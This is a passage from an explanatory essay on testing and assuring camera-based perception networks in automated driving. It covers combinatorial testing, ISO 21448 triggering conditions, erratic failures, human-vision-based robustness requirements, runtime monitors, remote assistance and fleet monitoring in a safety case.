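The minimum for pairs is somewhat above 16, because 16 tests can cover every pair for at most five such factors. The third column gives the upper limit that Cheng and Yan prove, since each new test adds at least one new combination.

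Pairwise tests can easily miss a failure that depends on three factors. A set of 24 tests covers at most 24 of the 64 combinations of any three factors. If the detector fails only at one combination of fog, sun height and road wetness, the set has at best a 3 in 8 chance of including it.

### Do a network's failures involve few factors?

Software engineers accept this gap because they have found that most failures involve only a few factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components (2019)* cites studies in which tests covering combinations of two to four factors could find more than 90% of software failures. The bibliography of ISO 21448 lists a 2012 report on combinatorial testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

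A plausible reason for the finding in conventional software is that programmers write rules such as "if the speed is above 60 and the wipers are on", and few rules mention six things at once. Nobody writes rules like these for a neural network, whose output can depend on thousands of pixels together. The finding might still hold for factors such as fog and glare, which affect the image in only a few ways, but this needs testing.

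Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to test combinations of image changes in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used 19 road photographs and three networks that steer from camera images, including Autumn and Chauffeur, which Ul Haq and colleagues also tested. They varied blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and shift, with ten settings for each. For each photograph they kept only the settings that, applied alone, altered the steering of all three networks by no more than 2.5 degrees. They then built pairwise tests, in which every pair of remaining settings from two different types of change appears at least once. For one photograph, 29 of the 121 tests pushed Autumn's steering angle beyond the permitted difference, and 95 did so for Chauffeur.

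Changes that are harmless alone can therefore cause failures together. This does not show that testing pairs of changes is enough. A test could apply several of the seven changes at once, so some failures may have required more than two, and the experiment did not include test sets covering every triple for comparison. A rotated or shifted photograph may also require a different steering angle. Chandrasekaran and colleagues claim only "initial support" for their hypothesis that few factors cause a network's failures.

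Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *TestifAI* by checking predictions against measurements. They used three kinds of image change, each absent or at one of five strengths, which gives 216 combinations. They trained a small statistical model on the results for the 91 combinations with at most two changes, then used it to predict the network's accuracy on the 125 with all three.

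If the changes acted independently, the predicted accuracy under all of them together would be the product of the accuracies under each. A network that stays correct on 90% of images under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third would be correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three. But changes often interact, and the model estimates those interactions from the pairs.

More than 90% of the 216 estimates were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. This overstates how well the method predicts, because the model had already been given the results for 91 of them. As many as a sixth of the other 125 could have been off by more than 0.1. When all three changes were strong, the largest error in the average over those tests was 0.109. The five tasks included detecting objects in 1,000 urban driving images, where the predictions were good, and recognizing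 German traffic signs, where errors were larger and more variable.

Pairs therefore seem to carry most of the information about accuracy averaged over a dataset. But a developer who knows that accuracy is 50% still does not know which half of the images the network will get wrong, and Arif and colleagues did not try to predict that. Pairwise testing can also miss erratic failures. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing (2022)* explains that the tester has to reduce a continuous factor such as fog density to a finite set of values. A network that fails at a density between two of these values can pass every test, even if fog is the only factor involved.

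### A definition that no experiment can refute

In ISO's road-sign example, the triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads the system to misread the sign. Every error results from some circumstance, so every dangerous perception error has a triggering condition by definition, and no experiment can produce a counterexample. Even the random noise in a single exposure may count as a triggering condition, since ISO allows a scene to include the state of the vehicle.

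No experiment can therefore refute the concept of a triggering condition, but a list based on it has no end. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the developer can record the condition as "pedestrian at 31.4 metres, edge of coat between two columns of pixels, this pattern of noise", which is accurate but will never apply again. The developer can instead record "pedestrian in light haze", which will apply often, but the detector will find the pedestrian on most of those occasions. ISO asks for a "specific" condition but does not say how specific it has to be.

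Cheng and Yan put a similar problem in mathematical form. They call an equivalence class, such as all images of a straight road in sunny weather, a "believed equivalence" because experts believe that the network treats the whole group alike until a test contradicts them. In their example, the network misses a white vehicle on a straight, sunny road covered with snow. If the developers do not change the network, they have to refine the categories by splitting an existing one or adding a new one, such as snow on the road.

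Adding a category can always make the groups consistent again. Cheng and Yan prove that it is enough for the new category to separate the new failure from all earlier tests. Because this is always possible, the new category is informative only if it lets us predict something about images that nobody has tested yet. Cheng and Yan try to ensure this by examining small changes to the failing input, so that they do not create a group with a single member.

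Refining the categories to include snow is progress and takes little extra testing. With four more tests on snowy roads, the developer can pair snow with every level of the other ten factors, although the number of full combinations doubles to 2,097,152. If failures are erratic, however, the developer may have to add a category for each new one, and none of these categories would help anticipate the next failure.

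An experiment can refute a claim about a particular list, such as the claim that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in haze of a stated density. The duty to search for triggering conditions is also narrower than it sounds. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, the 2019 edition stated that triggering events "shall be identified", but its list of things to consider in perception tests was explicitly not comprehensive.

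### Koopman's infinite edge cases

Koopman wrote in 2026 that there are, "for practical purposes, an infinite number of edge cases". He means situations that the training data under-represent, even if those situations are common. Heavy parkas in summer would be an edge case, and so would construction workers' vests if the developers avoided construction sites when collecting data.

Many of his cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a person may stand with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data surely include pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed.

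Koopman's definition has the same property as ISO's. If the equipment is not defective, he counts any mistake by the car as an edge case "by definition", though he acknowledges that some people may object.

Haze has infinitely many densities, but a developer can cover them with a handful of tests if the detector gets steadily worse as the haze thickens. An infinite number of cases becomes a problem when a correct response to one case does not carry over to the next. Koopman's examples suggest that this often happens with situations a person can describe. Erratic failure is a separate problem, because two nearly identical views of an ordinary scene can produce different results. This problem would remain even if a developer could list all of Koopman's situations.

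Researchers closer to the carmakers also expect gaps in any list of triggering conditions. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* calls the number of triggering conditions in the real world infinite and impossible to cover manually. It proposes to capture most of them by starting from the weaknesses of perception. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider it infeasible to build datasets that cover all real-world situations, and want developers to concentrate on critical inputs. Adee and colleagues accept that their model may be incomplete even after many rounds, and that new conditions can appear as the world changes. They attribute the difficulty to the open environment, citing Simon Burton and colleagues.

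Czarnecki and Kuwajima object for a different reason. They think the danger lies in patterns of errors over time, so a list of conditions that cause single misses would not yet describe it. The bibliography of ISO 21448 includes a paper co-authored by Czarnecki and Rick Salay on measuring how uncertain a network is. That uncertainty can be measured without naming its cause.

Neither Koopman nor the researchers at Bosch and DENSO claim that developers can write a complete list of triggering conditions, but they differ on how much that matters. Koopman doubts that developers can soon make the remaining risk small enough without remote human help, while the Bosch and DENSO researchers offer ways to extend the list as failures turn up.

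### The reply that the standards allow for unknowns

A defender of ISO 21448 can reply that ISO never claimed every triggering condition could be listed. ISO states that functional insufficiencies can be known or unknown at any point in a system's life. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems (2021)*, the approach is original because it explicitly addresses unknown, unsafe situations, including those for which developers provide no training data.

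This is correct, so the standard does not depend on a complete list. The test-driving argument for unknown scenarios also holds, because dangerous events can be counted without knowing their causes. Erratic failure causes trouble earlier, when a developer tries to turn an unknown scenario into a known one.

Suppose a car misses a pedestrian on 1 in 50 nearly identical approaches, and a test driver reports one of the misses. The developer rebuilds the scene on a test track and repeats it ten times. The chance that all ten runs go well is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so the developer may well record the scenario as harmless. The developer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. ISO's four areas classify scenarios as hazardous or harmless, but this scenario fails on only some runs.

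### The reply that sensitivity is the insufficiency

A defender can also fit erratic failure into ISO's causal chain. The functional insufficiency would be the network's sensitivity to small changes, and the triggering condition would be whatever produces those changes, such as haze or vibration. ISO's wording supports this, since it names sensor input variations as a source of danger and notes that a sensor's mounting can matter because vibration makes its output noisy. The developer would then not need to list failing images.

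The reply works when the condition changes how often the detector fails. If the detector loses pedestrians in haze and rarely in clear air, the developer can lower the speed in haze or exclude it from the operational design domain. If vibration is responsible, a stiffer camera mount may help. The developer can check whether it is responsible by running the same scenes with and without the vibration.

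Listing a triggering condition stops helping when the condition is always present. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a camera that takes ten frames per second moves 1.5 metres between frames, so the camera hardly ever captures the same image twice. If that movement alone is enough to change the network's output, the triggering condition is driving itself. The developer cannot exclude driving from the operational design domain, and listing it doesn't identify anything specific to test. The developer has to measure the network's sensitivity and either reduce it or make the rest of the car tolerate it.

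### The reply that a condition only raises the failure rate

The argument against listing is much weaker if a triggering condition only has to make failure more likely. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* takes roughly this approach. It compares a function's performance under a potential triggering condition with its normal performance, and uses the difference to confirm the condition and find the level at which it starts to matter. If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in clear air and 1 in 100 in haze, haze is a triggering condition, even though nobody can predict which pedestrians the detector will miss.

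The calculation by Putze and colleagues needs only such conditional probabilities, so a developer could still do it even if every step of the argument against listing is true. But the developer would then depend on each probability staying the same when the network changes or the car drives somewhere else.

Developers often retrain their networks, sometimes to change the rates, as Michaelis and colleagues did for fog with stylised training images. A rate measured on the old network is therefore weak evidence about the new one. There seem to be no published measurements of how much the rates for individual conditions change when a developer retrains a driving detector on more data of the same sort. The nearest evidence comes from different networks for the same task. On one photograph used by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the steering of a network called Rambo stayed within the limit in 96%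 of the pairwise tests, but Chauffeur's did so in only 16%.

Measuring the rates again takes a lot of data. By the rule that applies to test driving, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters in haze without a miss to have 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in those conditions. For 1,000 listed conditions, that is 3 million encounters after every retraining. Running stored recordings through the new network takes little effort, but only recordings it has not trained on count as evidence. If the developer adds the missed pedestrians to the training data, the detector will probably find those pedestrians next time, whether or not it has improved on the road.

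A new network could also have the same failure rate as the old one but fail on different scenes. The old network might miss 5 pedestrians in 1,000 recordings, and the new one 5 others. The table of rates would still be valid, but any list of specific failing scenes would be out of date. A developer can check this by comparing the two sets of misses. If many of them differed while the rate stayed the same, that would be good evidence of erratic failure. Koopman reports a different problem, that training aimed at a known failure may not remove it.

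Rates can also change from place to place. Suppose that in haze the detector misses 1 in 20 pedestrians wearing pale coats and never misses anyone else. In a town where 2% of pedestrians wear pale coats, its miss rate in haze is 1 in 1,000. In a town where 10% do, the rate is 1 in 200, although the network and the haze are the same. A developer who knew about the coats could give them their own row in the table. If nobody has identified what differs between the towns, the developer sees only that the haze rate measured in the first is wrong in the second.

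Adee and colleagues tested whether the type of road affected how often their lidar system missed vehicles. They had 199,645 data points from highways and 863 (about 0.4% of the total) from towns. Adding road type to the model reduced the number of unexplained scenes by 4%, and the experts judged the evidence inconclusive.

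## What can a developer rely on besides a list of conditions?

Developers can take several measures without identifying the cause of a failure in advance. They can require a network to tolerate any image changes that people tolerate, train it on altered images, and have the car check for unfamiliar input. They can also give the car more time to recover from errors, and keep measuring after release. All of these help against graded failure, but with erratic failure they mostly help developers measure the problem or limit the harm.

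### Requirements based on human vision

A developer who requires a network to be robust in fog has to say how much fog. Boyue Caroline Hu, Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues take the limit from human eyesight. If a change to an image does not stop people from recognising an object, it should not stop the network either. An early version of the method, by Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, has three steps:

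1. Choose a change that people cope with and decide how the output should respond. Added noise should change nothing. If an object moves within the image, its box should move with it and its label should stay the same.
2. Describe the change by a formula with a parameter, such as the variance of the noise.
3. Raise the parameter until software that models human vision judges that people would notice the change. The network has to keep its output up to that value.

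They tried this on the object detector YOLOv4 with one street image. The software set the limit for invisible noise at a variance of 0.067. Noise with a variance of only 0.001 made YOLOv4 label a sign as a traffic light and find a car it had missed in the original image. This looks like erratic failure in a detector of the kind that cars use, but one image cannot show how common it is. The limit is also doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a variance of 0.067 shifts a typical pixel by about a quarter of the full range, which people would surely notice.

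Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, instead showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether they contained a car. Each image had one of eight kinds of change, such as frost, blur or a change in brightness, which the researchers chose with the help of the CV-HAZOP checklist. They measured every change on a common scale, Δv, from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (all visual information lost). This is useful because the same setting can have opposite effects. Brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark image and harder to see in a bright one.

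The researchers then looked for two thresholds in the answers. One is the Δv at which people become significantly less accurate than they are on the original images. The other is the Δv at which their answers start to differ significantly from the answers they gave for the originals. For frost the thresholds were 0.84 and 0.91, and for random colour changes both were 0.48. Each threshold gives a requirement for the network:

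- **Correctness:** up to the accuracy threshold, the network must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals.
- **Consistency:** up to the consistency threshold, the network must keep at least as many of its answers as it keeps after barely visible changes.

The consistency requirement is more useful against erratic failure because it also counts changed answers that cancel out in an average score. In one test of seven networks on compressed images, the network that ranked second for accuracy on a standard benchmark ranked last for consistency. A developer can also check consistency without human labels, because the check compares two outputs of the same network.

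None of the 13 image classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, but a network that is exactly as accurate on changed images as on the originals would pass this test only 5% of the time, however many images the developer used. The network ResNet50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points, so the result is compatible with no loss. ResNet50 would have passed if the developer had allowed a drop of 2 points, because the upper limit on its loss is about 1.5 points.

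These were tests of classifiers, which only name what is in an image. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to detectors by splitting detection into two tasks:

precision of detection = precision of location × precision of label, given the location

If 80% of a detector's boxes are in the right place and 90% of those have the right label, its precision is 72%. Splitting precision this way lets the researchers use separate human limits for location and labels. They compared two person detectors with the same average precision, 0.39, so that measure alone gives no reason to choose between them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a detector meets the human-based requirements, the first scored 0.77 for location and 0.84 for labels, and the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. For emergency braking, a developer might prefer the second, which locates people better,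 because a car should usually brake for an obstacle in its path even if the detector mislabels it.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 classifiers with 7,718 people, using 14 kinds of corruption at continuously varying strengths. For motion blur, the five fixed severities of the usual benchmark cover only a third of the range of visible change. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and only the best matched human consistency. People responded similarly to different kinds of noise, but under strong noise the networks did better with one kind than another. A developer therefore cannot assume that a network handles two kinds of noise equally well just because they look alike.

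Two features of this method limit its use against erratic failure. The scale Δv applies to changes in pixel values but not to shifts and rotations, and researchers first documented sudden changes in classifiers' answers under small shifts. Shen and colleagues also fit a smooth curve that can only fall as the corruption gets stronger, so a network whose accuracy dipped and recovered as noise increased would appear to get steadily worse.

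### Training on altered images

Developers can also add weather, noise or blur to the training images. Shen and colleagues retrained a version of ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images with the corruptions they were testing. Its accuracy on images with a blur that imitates frosted glass rose from 47% to 65%, averaged over all strengths of the blur. The share of answers that stayed the same as for the original image rose from 50% to 74%. Such training can make a network more consistent as well as more accurate, at least for corruptions it has trained on.

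Whether the gains carry over to other corruptions is less clear. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise 14 kinds of traffic sign and tested it in simulated snow and rain at five severities. They trained some versions on images from a generator, software that had learned from examples how bad weather changes a sign. Another used AugMix, a popular method that mixes simple image operations and does not imitate weather. The table shows accuracy at the highest severity of rain.

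| Training images, in addition to clean ones | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| AugMix | 29.7% |
| Learned heavy rain, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| Learned heavy rain, chosen to be hardest for the network | 62.8% |
| Learned mild rain, chosen at random | 66.1% |
| Learned mild rain, chosen to be hardest for the network | 70.2% |

Training with general-purpose image alterations made the network much worse in rain than training with none. Training on mild rain prepared it better for the heaviest rain than training on heavy rain did, so a developer would have had to test the recipes to find the best one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AugMix because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out its original penalty for giving different answers to differently altered copies of the same image. That penalty is the part of AugMix that most directly addresses erratic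 failure.

Other results are more encouraging. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on artificially generated pictures and on pictures in altered artistic styles. It reports the best results so far on three benchmarks of small corrupted images, with accuracies of 93.5%, 74.9% and 50.9%. Artistic styles don't imitate noise or fog, so some of the benefit presumably carried over to corruptions absent from the training data. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports that augmenting the training data consistently improves robustness to corruption. That can be true on average over many corruptions but false for a particular one, as it was in heavy rain.

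Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found a strong correlation between networks' average performance on synthetically corrupted images and on images recorded in real bad weather. A developer can therefore use synthetic images to choose between networks, but a correlation between averages does not give a network's failure rate in a particular fog.

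In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images only and tested them on recordings of fog, rain, snow and night. The largest loss in performance was 62.9%, at night. They attribute such losses solely to the change in conditions, although the test images also come from a different dataset. The night images contain only 22 trucks, which determine a quarter of the night score if that score is an average over the four kinds of object.

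A developer could test how well training prepares a network for conditions that nobody has listed. If the list has 20 conditions, the developer trains the network on 19 of them, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each condition. The average result on the omitted conditions is a rough estimate of how the network would do under a condition missing from the list. Unlisted conditions are probably stranger than the listed ones, which would make the estimate too optimistic.

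### Monitors that flag unfamiliar input

A runtime monitor is software that checks the perception network while the car is driving. It may measure how much the current image differs from the training images, or how confident the network is. If the value crosses a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the car can respond. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys these monitors.

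The network's own confidence is a poor signal of its accuracy. In the heaviest rain, the AugMix network in the traffic-sign tests had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 54.6%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84%, although it was right less than a third of the time. Under the same assumption, the network with an accuracy of 62.8% had an average confidence of about 83%, so a monitor based only on average confidence could hardly have distinguished the two.

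A monitor's detection and false-alarm rates depend on the threshold, the network and what counts as unfamiliar. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also flags more ordinary ones. Researchers often fix the detection rate at 95% and report the resulting false-alarm rate. A low false-alarm rate per frame can still mean many false alarms per hour, because a camera that takes ten frames per second produces 36,000 frames in an hour. The last column of the table assumes that a false alarm lasts ten frames on average, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

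| False alarms per frame | Frames falsely flagged per hour | Separate false alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 1,800 | 180 |
| 1 in 100 | 360 | 36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 36,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a camera records 10 frames per second and 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. A monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and falsely flags 1 ordinary frame in 100 would flag about 3 unfamiliar frames and 360 ordinary ones per hour, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged frames would be unfamiliar. The developer could have the car react only after five flagged frames in a row. This would remove practically all false alarms if they were independent from frame to frame. But if a false alarm continued into the next frame 90% of the time, the 360 frames would form about 36 false alarms per hour, averaging ten frames each, and about 24 of them would still last at least five frames. Waiting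 for the fifth frame would also take 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels six metres.

This kind of monitor works for fog or snow that was rare in training. It is unlikely to help much against erratic failure, where the network is right on one frame and wrong on a nearly identical one. Both frames are about equally far from the training data, so the monitor would flag both or neither.

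The car might catch some errors by running the detector on each frame and on a copy with slight noise or a small shift, and raising an alarm when the results disagree. This applies the consistency requirement while driving and needs no labels. It roughly doubles the computation, and it cannot catch an error that the network makes on both images. A developer would also have to measure its false alarms, since detections of distant objects may often disagree without any danger.

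### Narrowing the domain, slowing down and stopping

Excluding dense fog from the operational design domain (ODD) works only if the car can recognise dense fog, and NHTSA examined that ability in its evaluation of Tesla's software. The exclusion does not prevent a failure that can occur in any weather.

Slowing down depends less on the cause. Suppose that fog reduces the distance at which a car detects obstacles to 40 metres, and the road is wet. By the stopping-distance formula of Vassilev and colleagues, with a reaction time of one second, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at 42 kilometres per hour or less. At 30 kilometres per hour, it could miss the obstacle for the first two seconds and still stop in time. With a camera at ten frames per second, that gives the detector about 20 more frames to find the obstacle.

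As with tracking, the extra frames protect the car against flicker, but much less against a long miss with no visible cause. Slowing down also makes a collision less severe if the car does not stop in time, whatever caused the error.

A car that stops in a traffic lane can be hit from behind. At 24 false alarms per hour, a car that stopped for each one would stop every two and a half minutes on average. A developer could reserve stopping for long or strong alarms and have the car slow down gently for the others. The safety case would then need separate evidence for each response, including how often the car does it unnecessarily.

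### Remote assistance

Companies with driverless taxis also use people at a distance, who advise the car when it is unsure. Koopman thinks driverless taxis are not currently viable without them, except within very narrow operating limits. He argues that the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions:

1. The car has to know when to ask for help.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. A live picture may not show whether a pedestrian lying on the ground has tripped or has been hit.
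3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
4. Someone has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, for instance through training and monitoring, because the car often cannot correct them. If an assistant wrongly reports a green light, the car will probably drive through a red one.

Koopman thinks the first condition is far from being met because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and the calibration errors in heavy rain support his view. Erratic failures make the condition even harder to meet, because nothing prompts the car to ask for help when its detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary scene.

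The third condition rules out remote help for sudden dangers. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a scene. A car at 15 metres per second reaches a pedestrian 80 metres ahead in just over five seconds, so it has to stop or avoid her by itself. Remote assistance is useful after the car has stopped safely, for example in front of a closed road.

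False alarms also affect how many assistants a company needs. If each of 1,000 cars asked for help 24 times an hour and each request took 30 seconds, the company would need 200 assistants working at any time, even if the requests were evenly spread. Koopman warns that requests can arrive together, for example when a power cut affects many cars.

### Monitoring after release

In all three standards, the developer's work continues after customers start using the car. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 covers the operation phase, and ISO/PAS 8800 has a similar clause for AI systems. The August 2024 draft of that clause covers collecting field data, evaluating risk in the field, periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, and retraining, followed by renewed validation and approval. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold. If an indicator crosses its threshold,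 the developer has reason to doubt a particular claim in the safety case.

An indicator gives an earlier warning when the event it tracks is more common. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives ten hours a day, for a total of 10,000 hours a day. If the cars cause one injury per 10 million hours, the developer would wait nearly three years on average for the first one. A less serious event, such as brief false braking, might occur once per 1,000 hours. The fleet would then record ten a day, and the developer would probably notice a doubling within about two days.

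The delay grows if the problem occurs only under a rare condition. If haze accounts for 1% of driving time and the doubling affects only false brakings in haze, gathering the same number of events takes about 100 times as long, or 200 days. By then, the developer may have retrained the network and would have to start counting again.

An indicator can only count events that a person or system notices. If a car misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the drive looks uneventful. The developer can find some of these misses afterwards. If the car first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, software can trace her path back through the recording and check whether she was in view at 60 metres. It can also count how often tracked objects disappear for a frame or two. These counts could fill the gap in published measurements of how often driving detectors flicker, but they would still omit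 any pedestrian the car never detects.

### Combining the measures in one safety case

A safety case can combine these measures if each claim has evidence and a sign that would show the claim no longer holds. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends writing each performance requirement with the conditions under which it applies. For example, a detector must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away under all the conditions in a given row of a table. This shows which conditions the developer has covered, but the safety case also needs a claim about all conditions outside the table.

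For example, the car that sometimes brakes for things that are not there had a limit of 100 injuries per billion hours, and the listed conditions accounted for 70 of those. Its developer could write the argument as follows.

| Claim | Evidence before release | Sign that the claim no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Listed conditions cause at most 70 injuries per billion hours | A failure rate for each condition, from recordings not used in training | The rate under one condition rises in the fleet |
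| Unlisted conditions, including failures that nobody can explain, cause at most 30 | 400,000 hours of test driving without a false braking for an unlisted reason | 12 or more such events in the fleet within 90 days |
| The network rarely changes its output after changes that people tolerate | Consistency tests with a stated permitted drop | Detections flicker more often in the fleet |
| The tracker ignores brief false detections | Simulated drives with false detections of different lengths | More false brakings per false detection |

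The claim about unlisted conditions is an assumption that the developer makes openly and then tests. It rests on the earlier estimate that the car may brake falsely for unlisted reasons at most once per 133,000 hours. The fleet drives 900,000 hours in 90 days, so a fleet exactly at this limit would have about 7 such events and about a 4% chance of reaching the threshold of 12. At twice the limit, the chance would be about 70%. If the assumption is wrong by a factor of two, the developer therefore has a fair chance of discovering this within three months, but would have to accept the additional risk in the meantime.

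An assessor can question each part of this claim. Engineers may blame listed causes too readily, so the developer could count every event without a proven cause as unlisted, which makes the test stricter. The estimate also assumes that a vehicle is close behind in at most 1 case in 5, and the fleet can measure that rate directly. After each retraining, the fleet would need 40 days to drive the 400,000 hours again.

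Missed pedestrians would need their own branch of the argument, which would rely more on lower speeds and a second type of sensor. The developer would also have to state an assumption about unexplained misses, with a number and an indicator. This is harder than for false braking, because the car records every time it brakes but not every pedestrian it fails to detect.
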